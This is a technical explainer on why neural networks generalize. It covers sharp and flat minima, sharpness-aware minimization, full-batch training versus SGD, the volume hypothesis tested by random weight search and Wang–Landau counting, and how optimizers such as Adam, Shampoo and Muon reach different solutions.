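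Hoffer and colleagues still thought flatness might matter. They found that the distance from the starting weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so if 100 steps cover some distance, covering twice as much takes about 10,000. They suggested that reaching a wide minimum requires moving far from the starting weights. Their result rules out large minibatches as the cause of poor generalization, but sharp minima could still be the cause.

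### The same function can be flat or sharp

Every point on the curve ab = 1 gives the two-weight network the same function, but sharpness ranges from 2 upward without limit along the curve. This is a basic problem with using sharpness to judge minima.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that ReLU networks have the same property. For any positive α, max(0, αz) equals α·max(0, z), so we can multiply the weights entering a layer by α and divide those leaving it by α without changing any prediction. If a minimum has any curvature, some choice of α makes it as sharp as we like.

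Measuring flatness by the volume of the region of nearly constant loss doesn't solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite around such a minimum, so all minima are equally flat by this measure. In the two-weight network, for example, the loss is within 0.005 of its lowest value wherever ab is between 0.9 and 1.1. The part of this strip between a = 1 and a = A has an area of 0.2·ln A, which grows without limit as A increases.

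The rescaling objection shows that a solution can be good without being flat. Sharpness may still be informative about the minima that training usually finds, because SGD tends to move away from very unbalanced points such as (10, 0.1). The objection also doesn't provide an example of a flat minimum that generalizes badly, since rescaling leaves the function unchanged.

### Sharpness that rescaling cannot change

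One reply is to measure sharpness in relative terms. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, suppose a changes by a fraction s and b by a fraction t, with s² + t² at most 0.01. The largest rise in loss is then about 0.011 at every point on the curve. If the weights could instead move a fixed distance of 0.1, the largest rise would be 0.011 at (1, 1) but 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

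In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested how well more than 40 measures predict generalization. In their main experiment, they trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: minibatch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss and compared the measures with the gap between training and test accuracy.

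They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Worst-case sharpness with movements proportional to the weights scored highest of the weight-based measures, at 0.484, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. Sharpness with movements of a fixed size scored 0.400, the length of the weight vector 0.073, and the number of weights −0.175.

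A high score can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting. In this test, sharpness relative to the weights averaged 0.516, while the depth measure would score 0.11. This is good evidence that sharpness contains information about small image networks beyond their depth.

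*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent models. Unlike earlier work, it found that the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. The paper compared networks that shared an architecture and a training set, including 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%.

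They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds. On one set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between error rate and sharpness was never above 0.04. Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, the sharper ones did better on unusual images such as sketches. This is probably because higher learning rates gave flatter solutions but also destroyed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original training set.

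To check whether size or architecture was responsible, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness predicted test error well, but it did not do so between groups with different augmentation. Among the transformers, it did not predict test error well even within a group. Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, and a higher learning rate improves test error in some settings and worsens it in others. This could explain much of sharpness's success as a predictor in earlier studies, which varied the learning rate and minibatch size.

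They also showed that the right measure depends on the data, using the diagonal linear network, which multiplies two weights for each input feature. They made a simplifying assumption about the inputs and scaled each weight's movement by a factor based on the ratio of the two weights in its pair. The average rise in loss after random movements is then proportional to the sum of the products' absolute values, while the worst-case rise depends only on the largest. For example, a sparse solution with products (3, 0) has a sum of 3, and an even solution with products (2, 2) has a sum of 4, so the sparse solution is flatter on average. The largest products are 3 and 2, so the even solution is flatter in the worst case. If each weight moved in proportion to its own size instead, the average rise would depend on the sum of the squared products, which is 9 for the sparse solution and 8 for the even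 one, so the even solution would be flatter on average too. The useful ranking depends on whether the true weights are sparse.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Rather than measuring flatness after training, we can train for it. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the training loss with the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights:

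minimize, over w, the maximum of L(w + e) over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

They also kept an ordinary weight penalty. Their justification is a PAC-Bayes argument, which bounds the expected loss by this maximum plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Finding the exact maximum at each step would be too slow, so their method, SAM, estimates it with one uphill move:

1. Draw a minibatch and compute its gradient ĝ at the current weights w.
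2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρĝ/‖ĝ‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the same minibatch at this new point.
4. Go back to w and subtract η times the new gradient.

Each step needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an SGD step. In the two-weight network, with full batches and η = ρ = 0.1, the gradient at (2, 0.51) is (0.0102, 0.04). An uphill move of length 0.1 leads to about (2.025, 0.607), where the gradient is (0.139, 0.463), nearly 12 times as long. Subtracting 0.1 times this second gradient from the original weights gives (1.986, 0.464), while an ordinary step would give (1.999, 0.506).

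The SAM step reduces a² − b² by about 0.28%, compared with 0.0004% for the ordinary step. It also crosses the curve ab = 1, and the next step crosses back. SAM therefore keeps moving toward (1, 1) even without gradient noise, whereas full-batch gradient descent settles on the curve. This movement doesn't improve the network's predictions on new inputs, because the network still computes the same function.

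On CIFAR-10, SAM lowered a wide ResNet's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%, even though Foret and colleagues allowed SGD up to twice as many epochs to make up for SAM's extra computation. On ImageNet, SAM lowered ResNet-152's best error from 20.3% to 18.4%. The largest gains came with wrong labels. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, a small ResNet reached 68.8% test accuracy with SGD and 93.4% with SAM.

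SAM also found flatter solutions. In one wide ResNet, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with random noise instead of an uphill move. Averaging gradients at several randomly shifted copies of the weights gave lower sharpness and better test accuracy than plain gradient descent on CIFAR-10 for three kinds of network.

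These results show that SAM works, but not that flatness is the reason. Foret and colleagues found that SAM generalized better when it computed the uphill move separately for each small group of examples. Sharpness measured on small groups also predicted the generalization gap better than sharpness on the whole training set, although their theorem is about the whole training set.

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found three outcomes in two-layer ReLU networks, depending on the data and the architecture. In some cases, flatness provably guarantees generalization. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, and methods that minimize sharpness also fail. In a third set of cases, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly but these methods still generalize, so something other than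 low sharpness must be helping them.

### A perfectly flat minimum that generalizes badly

Schliserman and colleagues constructed a smooth convex problem that separates flatness from generalization. It extends the earlier example with random bits, in which some weight probably has a bit of 0 in every training example, so that no example tests it. They added one more weight, u, that every example tests, and changed the loss to

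½ max(√(Σᵢ z(i)w(i)² + u²) − R, 0)²

The loss is exactly zero until the square root exceeds R. If R = 0.1 and we set the untested weight to 1 and the others to 0, the training loss is zero and stays zero after any change of length up to 0.1, so no minimum could be flatter at that scale. But half of all new examples test this weight, so the expected loss is ¼(0.9)², or about 0.20.

If u is 0.1 and every other weight is 0, the loss is zero on every possible example, so this solution is optimal. It is also sharp, because any increase in u raises the loss. Setting all the weights to zero gives a good minimum that is flat, so flatness does not separate good solutions from bad ones here.

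A training method might still choose the good flat minimum. Schliserman and colleagues therefore analysed gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss, which SAM only estimates. They built a related problem on which this method reaches a flat minimum whose expected loss stays high, even though ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalize optimally on smooth convex problems of this kind.

They proved that SAM can fail in another way, by ending at a sharp minimum when a flat one exists. Consider a single weight w with the loss ½ max(w − 0.5, 0)². Starting from w = 0.6 with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, SAM moves down to about 0.497 in four steps and stops, because the gradient there is zero and gives no uphill direction, even though a small increase in w would still raise the loss. Descent on the exact worst-case loss would continue toward w = 0.3, where the loss is zero everywhere within ρ.

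SAM can also generalize badly. Its uphill move always has length ρ, even when the gradient is tiny, so a negligible slope can have a large effect. Schliserman and colleagues arranged the loss so that each step moves a new untested weight by about ηρ in a harmful direction. After T steps, the expected loss is on the order of η²ρ²T. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this expression reaches 0.25 after 10,000 steps.

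These worst-case constructions use particular data and settings, and they need at least 2ⁿ weights for n examples, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 examples. They rule out a general proof that SAM does as well as SGD on smooth convex losses, but they don't imply that it will do worse on an image network. Schliserman and colleagues left open whether fewer weights would be enough, and whether there are problems in which every flat minimum is bad.

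### Confident mistakes and small training sets

Flat solutions can be bad even in networks without an enormous number of weights. In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) proved that flat solutions of two-layer networks with a single input can overfit with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, although earlier work had proved that they cannot with the squared loss.

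Under the logistic loss, a network that has memorized random labels can be as flat as we like if its predictions are confident enough, because the loss flattens as confidence grows. Qiao and Wang took n evenly spaced inputs with arbitrary labels of +1 or −1, and built a network whose output at each input is γ times its label. The sharpness is at most of the order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, this bound is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20.

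They also proved that networks with small enough weights don't overfit and, under further assumptions, that flat solutions predict well over the range of inputs where the network is uncertain. They did not show that gradient descent reaches the bad solutions.

The amount of training data raises a different difficulty. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared them all by their loss on the same small fraction of the training data. They moved each network's weights in 500 random directions until this loss exceeded 0.1, then used the distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding low-loss region.

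The networks trained on the small fraction of the data had the largest regions and the worst test accuracy. Those trained on more data also fitted the small fraction, but their regions were much smaller. A search for the flattest minimum on the small dataset would therefore miss the better solutions.

Other networks, trained on the small fraction plus some wrongly labelled images, also had small regions, but they generalized badly. So the sharp minima of the small dataset include both very good and very bad solutions. Fan and colleagues argue that training finds the large regions, which are usually better than most sharp minima. They also argue that more data shrinks the old regions until better solutions are among the largest. In two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic with remainders, the minima training found were not the largest, so volume alone does not fully explain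 which minima training finds.

### Where flatness is useful

Flatness has proved most useful as a training target. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) can improve a network whether or not flatness is the whole reason, and users can check the result on held-out data. They need such data anyway to choose the neighborhood radius ρ, because the best value varies with the task.

Flatness is a less practical way to choose between finished networks than a test set. Fan and colleagues needed 50,000 passes over the dataset to measure one volume, whereas one pass over a test set estimates the expected loss directly. If no examples can be spared for testing, sharpness may help to rank small convolutional networks that share an architecture, training data and augmentation. It is not a safe way to choose between fine-tuned language models or between networks trained on different amounts of data. Low sharpness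 alone cannot guarantee that a particular network will generalize. A PAC-Bayes bound can, but it depends on the size of the weights as well as their tolerance to noise.

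## Experiments that replace SGD to see whether it is responsible

If step size and gradient noise are the reason SGD finds good solutions, a network trained without them should do worse on new inputs. Some researchers have tested this by removing the noise but keeping the gradient. Others also removed the gradient, drawing weights at random until the network fitted its training data.

### Training without gradient noise

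Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full batches and tried to match a strong SGD baseline. The baseline used minibatches of 128, momentum, weight decay, data augmentation and 300 epochs. When they switched to full batches and changed nothing else, accuracy on held-out images fell by 20 percentage points. They then revised the procedure step by step:

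| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, minibatches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, 3,000 epochs and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

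Full-batch training ran close to the edge of stability, and its loss sometimes rose sharply. Gradient clipping limits these jumps by shortening any gradient longer than 0.25 to that length while keeping its direction.

Geiping and colleagues added to the loss the penalty that Smith, Dherin and colleagues had derived as a hidden effect of SGD's finite steps. To compute it, they divided the training images into fixed blocks of 128, later 32, and used these blocks as the minibatches. In the two-weight network, with η = 0.1 and each example as its own block, the penalty shrinks a² − b² by about 0.25% per full-batch step, as fast as SGD's noise does.

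The experiment removed the noise but added a penalty to reproduce its average effect. Without the penalty, full-batch training was nearly two percentage points less accurate than SGD. Adding the penalty to SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as we would expect if SGD already had the penalty's benefit.

Matching SGD with full-batch training took a lot of tuning. Each full-batch run made ten times as many passes over the data as SGD, and a single experiment took 16 to 32 GPU hours. Several other remedies from research on large minibatches, including sharpness-aware minimization, gave no significant gain. The penalty without clipping reached only 91.08% accuracy. Once Geiping and colleagues had found the settings, any learning rate between 0.4 and 1.6 gave about 95%. The same settings matched SGD on three other networks, but a fourth, VGG-16, needed weaker clipping and still scored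 half a point below SGD. They also point out that SGD's standard settings came from an enormous amount of tuning.

Random cropping and flipping of the images is another source of noise. To remove it but keep the extra data, the researchers made ten randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image before training and never changed them. Full-batch training on these copies reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for SGD. With no augmentation at all, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% at its usual learning rate and 90.07% at twice that rate.

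Two smaller tests separate the effect of randomness from the effect of minibatches. SGD still reached 95.25% accuracy when it used the same minibatches in the same order in every epoch. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient left accuracy at 79% or lower. The benefit of minibatches therefore seems to come from taking steps on different parts of the data, and choosing those parts at random seems to matter little.

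### Drawing weights at random

Unlike full-batch training, guess-and-check doesn't use the gradient. It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and repeats until it finds a network that does.

Consider a single neuron with two inputs, each 1 or −1, which outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. A random search draws w₁, w₂ and b uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeats until the neuron fits the training set. If the training set requires an output of +1 for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), each draw fits with probability 7/24, so the search takes about 3.4 draws on average.

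Four functions fit these two examples, and they differ on the two inputs that the training set leaves out. One function is always +1 and another copies the first input, and each of these fills 1/12 of the space of weights. The other two depend on both inputs, and each fills 1/16. Guess-and-check therefore returns one of the two simpler functions 57% of the time, although it has no explicit preference for simplicity.

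*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposes that large networks generalize because the weights that fit the training data and generalize well fill far more of the weight space than those that fit and generalize badly. If this volume hypothesis is right, almost any method that finds a fit would probably find a good one, and SGD's own bias toward certain solutions would matter little.

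They tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, using 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 pictures. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, kept the networks that classified every training image correctly, and compared them with networks trained by SGD. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that already classifies correctly lowers its loss without changing any decision, so they divided out the size of the weights. They then grouped the networks by this normalized loss and found similar test accuracy for both methods within each group.

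According to Chiang's slides on *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do much better than guessing if networks were not grouped by normalized loss, because most guessed networks have a high normalized loss. Reaching a low normalized loss may be what SGD contributes, and comparing networks with equal normalized loss leaves that contribution out.

For larger training sets, where guessing takes too long, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches, such as changing one weight at a time. These searches also matched SGD on test images. Chiang and colleagues noted that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because such a search moves from one set of weights to a nearby one and does not sample the whole space.

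Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the set-up. LeNet's outputs are very large when its weights are between −1 and 1. If an image has a score of 10 on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, the slope of the logistic loss is about 0.00005, compared with 0.48 for a score of 0.1. So once SGD has classified the training images correctly, it barely changes the weights, even if the boundary runs close to some of those images.

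Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the random weights were drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which scales the random weights to the size of each layer, SGD rose to 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy did not change, because rescaling a layer doesn't affect which class the network predicts. When they started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, test accuracy improved in almost every case, although those networks already fitted the training data perfectly.

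The fits that SGD finds must therefore be rare among all the fits. But the architecture also contributes to accuracy on new images. A function that fitted the 16 images and answered at random elsewhere would be right on 50% of new images. Guess-and-check beats that by about 33 points, compared with 46 for SGD.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. As width increased, SGD improved, while guess-and-check and the chance that a guess would fit stayed about the same. With more layers, guess-and-check got worse and SGD either got worse or stayed level. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm of depth to the architecture, but say depth may well help with more data. They could not test this because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images, and their guess-and-check runs used at most 32.

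### Why random weights often give simple functions

In the example with one neuron, the simpler functions had only slightly more volume than the others, but in larger networks the differences can be enormous. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of getting a particular function from random weights varies by orders of magnitude and is higher for functions with short descriptions. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that this probability falls roughly exponentially as a function gets more complex. When they moved networks into a chaotic regime, where small changes to the input cause large changes in the output, the preference for simple functions weakened and the networks generalized worse. This is evidence that the preference helps cause good generalization.

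In 2021, Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD behaves much like a sampler that picks among the functions that fit the training data, choosing each in proportion to the volume of parameter space that produces it. Pakman and colleagues object that the argument needs strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein's results also count against it for small training sets, where SGD did far better than a random draw from the networks that fit the data.

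A preference for simple functions gives a generalization guarantee when the true function is simple. If a random guess produces the true function with probability one in a million, guess-and-check stops after about a million guesses on average, or earlier if another function fits first. So it in effect chooses among at most about a million candidates, roughly as many as a 20-bit description can distinguish. A bound similar to the one for networks with short descriptions therefore applies, and it doesn't depend on the total number of weights.

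Simple functions have this extra volume in a large ReLU network because most of the weights can be irrelevant. Suppose ten neurons per layer are enough for the task, and the network has 1,000. The other 990 neurons in a layer output zero if their biases are negative enough and their connections from the ten useful neurons are weak, and their outgoing weights can then take any value. Of the million connections between two such layers, only the 10,000 that leave the useful neurons have to lie in a narrow range. A function that needs all 1,000 neurons may constrain all million.

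Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this into a theorem for deep networks with continuous weights, which Buzaglo and colleagues had proved in 2024 for weights restricted to a finite set of values. Suppose that a network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true answers, and that guess-and-check searches a network of width W and depth D. The share of new inputs on which it errs by more than a set tolerance is then at most of the order of

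w·d·W·D / n

for n training examples, apart from logarithmic factors. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. This is a big improvement, but the bound still needs far more than 200,000 examples to be useful, and it gets worse as the network gets wider.

The theorem also has a version for wrong labels, which guess-and-check must fit too. If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least on the order of W·ε, however many examples there are. With a width of W = 1,000, it therefore guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

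Among functions that fit the training data, those with the most volume in weight space can also generalize badly. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, in which the network is a product of weight matrices that has to match some known measurements of a target matrix and recover the rest. They proved that guess-and-check generalizes worse as the weight matrices get wider and better as their number grows.

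A two-by-two matrix with first row (2, 1) and second row (1, ?) shows why. If the matrix has rank one, meaning that one row is a multiple of the other, the missing entry is 0.5. With two factors and k hidden neurons, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms, scaled to a fixed size. As k grows, the four entries behave more and more like independent draws from a bell curve. Fitting the three known entries then constrains the fourth less and less, and guess-and-check ends up filling it with a random number that averages zero.

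When a network multiplies many random matrices, each one tends to stretch one direction more than the other, and the stretching accumulates until the product is close to rank one. A deep product that fits the entries 2, 1 and 1 must then have a fourth entry close to 0.5. This is correct if the target has rank one, but if the missing entry is really 3, the deep network will almost always be wrong. Gradient descent from small weights also tends toward low rank, and because it does so in wide networks too, it has a provable advantage over guess-and-check there.

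Peleg and Hein found that depth made guess-and-check worse on images, whereas here depth improved it. This is probably because a deeper architecture favours different functions, which suit a rank-one matrix better than a small set of images.

### Counting the networks that fit

Guessing labels at random for 600 images in ten classes succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so guess-and-check is impractical for training sets of that size. Pakman and colleagues instead estimated the volumes by restricting every weight to 1 or −1, so that measuring volume means counting networks. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, to estimate how many of these settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy.

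The algorithm keeps a table with one cell for each combination of the two accuracies. Every cell starts with the value 1. The algorithm then walks through the space of weights:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure both accuracies of the new network, which determine its cell.
2. Divide the value in the old cell by the value in the new one. Keep the flips with this probability, or always if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise undo them.
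3. Multiply the value in the current cell by a factor f, which starts at about 2.7.
4. When the walk has visited all the cells about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue, until f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose one cell contains 1,000 networks and another contains 10. Random flips lead to the first cell about 100 times as often. The visits even out only when the first cell's value is about 100 times the second's, because the walk then rejects most moves into the first cell. The final values are proportional to the number of networks in each cell, even for cells with so few networks that plain sampling would never find them.

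Pakman and colleagues ran this for three small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes. Among the networks that classified every training image correctly, they looked for the test accuracy that the largest number of networks shared. The counts fall off so steeply on both sides of this peak that a random exact fit would almost certainly land near it. For the smallest network, the test accuracies were:

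| Data | Training images | Typical exact fit | Minibatch training | Full-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues call the minibatch results SGD, but neither kind of training used plain gradient descent, which cannot make small changes to weights that must be 1 or −1. Instead, they used Adam to update a separate set of real-valued weights, and rounded these to 1 or −1 whenever they computed a prediction.

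On MNIST, the advantage of SGD over a typical network that fits the training data exactly fell from 27 points with 30 images to 7 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture becomes the main influence as data accumulate. They use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with experiments on larger training sets that favour the volume hypothesis.

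The trend is weaker than this summary suggests. Nearly all of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, SGD's advantage grew slightly in three of the six combinations of network and data. Part of the narrowing may also come from measuring gaps in percentage points, which tend to shrink as all the accuracies rise. With 30 MNIST images, the typical exact fit made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. The typical exact fit was less accurate than both kinds of gradient training in all 18 comparisons.

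Full-batch training also beat minibatch training in 16 of the 18 cases, so something about following the gradient other than its noise led to the better fits. But these networks are tiny, with at most about 152,000 weights, and unlike ordinary networks, they restrict their weights to two values.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found more support for the volume hypothesis. They treated each weight as a particle moving along a line and used a version of the Wang–Landau method to estimate the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weights, at each level of training loss and test performance. Their networks had up to a million weights. At low training loss, the typical, high-entropy networks generally did better on test data than those trained with SGD. The journal version (2026) adds that the advantage was larger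 in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an earlier study by one of the same researchers, Ge Zhang, found that typical exact fits had high test accuracy on the simple task of classifying points on a spiral. The accuracy rose with depth, as it does in matrix factorization but not in Peleg and Hein's image networks.

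High entropy may have benefits that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks learned arithmetic with remainders, then had to memorize new, noisy data. High-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW fell to about 75%.

### What the dispute has settled

Geiping and colleagues showed that gradient noise is not necessary for good image classifiers by training several modern networks without it. They relied on an explicit penalty that copies part of SGD's behaviour, so their result does not show that the optimizer's bias toward certain solutions is unimportant.

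The strong form of the volume hypothesis, in which a typical exact fit is as good as one that SGD finds, fails for small training sets. Chiang and colleagues' evidence for it came mostly from a poor initialization and from comparing only networks with equal loss. A weaker form survives because random draws seldom produce the worst fits, even though LeNet can fit its few training images while misclassifying every test image. Most of what keeps a network away from the worst fits is present before training starts, and following the gradient then improves on the typical fit.

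Whether the optimizer's role becomes negligible on large training sets is still open. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it can, but Pakman and colleagues' results do not show this. The groups used different kinds of weights, networks and training, so the amount of data is only one possible reason for the disagreement. The counting is also slow. Pakman and colleagues' longest run took 645 hours for 600 images of handwritten digits.

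## How other optimizers reach different solutions

Most developers of large models compute a minibatch gradient, as in SGD, but transform it before taking the step. They usually use AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay applied directly to the weights, but the developers of the language models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon, which appeared in 2024. These optimizers are as local as SGD because they use only the gradients computed during training. But their steps point in different directions from SGD's, so they can reach different solutions.

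### Rescaling the gradient

The general method is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix P:

w ← w − ηPĝ

A good preconditioner P lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in sharp ones, as L-BFGS does. On a quadratic loss with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate η below 0.02 to converge, so each step removes less than 2% of the error in the flat direction. If P is the inverse of the Hessian, a single step with η = 1 reaches the minimum.

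The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so practical optimizers use substitutes that take less memory and computation. Adam's preconditioner P is diagonal, with one number per weight based on the typical size of that weight's gradients. This works well if the sharp and flat directions line up with individual weights. Suppose instead that the curvature is 100 when two weights rise together and 1 when one rises as the other falls. The Hessian then has 50.5 in both diagonal entries and 49.5 in the other two. Because the diagonal entries are equal, a diagonal P rescales both weights equally, which doesn't help. Only a non-diagonal P can use the off-diagonal entries, which measure how much a change in one weight alters the slope for the other.

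### What Shampoo and Muon do to a weight matrix

Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer introduced in 2018, gets a non-diagonal P cheaply by treating each layer's weights as a matrix W. For an m-by-n matrix with gradient G, one step goes as follows:

1. Add GGᵀ to an m-by-m matrix L, and GᵀG to an n-by-n matrix R. The entries of L record how much the gradients of each pair of rows overlap, and the entries of R do the same for columns.
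2. Compute L^(−1/4) and R^(−1/4).
3. Subtract η·L^(−1/4)·G·R^(−1/4) from W.

For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, L and R have 2 million entries between them, while a full P would have 10¹².

Unlike Shampoo, Muon doesn't keep the matrices L and R. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. For example, the gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of a pattern whose four entries are equal, with singular value 3, and a pattern whose diagonal entries have the opposite sign to the others, with singular value 1. An SGD step moves the weights three times as far along the first pattern as along the second. Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, so it follows only the first pattern. Muon sets both singular values to 1, which gives a step with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Shampoo's first step is the same as Muon's, but its later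 steps differ because L and R accumulate.

Computing singular values exactly at every step would be too slow. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, describe the usual approximation:

1. Average the recent gradients of the matrix, as momentum does.
2. Divide the result by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and call it X.
3. Replace X by 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, and do this five times.
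4. Subtract η times X from the weights.

Each round of the third step changes every singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and leaves the patterns unchanged. In the example, the singular values are 0.95 and 0.32 after the division, and 0.75 and 1.13 after five rounds, which is much closer to equal. Very weak patterns need more rounds, since a singular value that starts at 0.0001 only reaches about 0.05 in five. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the singular values in some late layers shrink almost in proportion to the size of the model, so five rounds will not be enough for those layers in the largest models. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten rounds.

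Muon updates only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW usually updates the rest, including the embeddings that turn words into numbers. In the smaller of Akhtar and colleagues' two language models, Muon updated only about 27% of the weights.

### Forgetting earlier tasks

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed. If a loss has a single minimum, every working optimizer ends there and only the speed differs. A neural network's loss has many minima, so the optimizer, like the architecture and the data, also affects which functions the network can reach in practice. Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to design optimizers that favour particular kinds of solution, even if those optimizers are slower.

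In the two-weight network, gradient descent with extremely small steps from (2, 0.25) reaches a minimum with sharpness 4.4. From the same point, Adam with extremely small steps moves both weights at the same speed and ends near (2.20, 0.45), where the sharpness is 5.1. The network computes the same function at both minima.

Training a neural network on a new task usually damages what it learned on earlier ones. Pascanu and colleagues tested whether the choice of optimizer affects this forgetting. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo from identical starting weights, tuned each optimizer separately, and stopped training on each task at the best test error. At the end, Shampoo had the best test results, averaged over the three tasks and ten random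 starts. The researchers attribute this advantage to less forgetting, since every optimizer had stopped at its best point on each task. The Shampoo network's hidden activations also varied in fewer directions.

Pascanu and colleagues had predicted this because SGD updates each weight as if it were the only one changing. Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂, both weights are zero and the target is 1. Either weight alone would have to move by 1. Gradient descent with η = 1 moves both by 1 and overshoots to 2, while a non-diagonal preconditioner can account for the overlap and move each by ½. Pascanu and colleagues think that repeated overshooting and correcting spreads what a network learns over more directions than it needs, which leaves less room for the next task.

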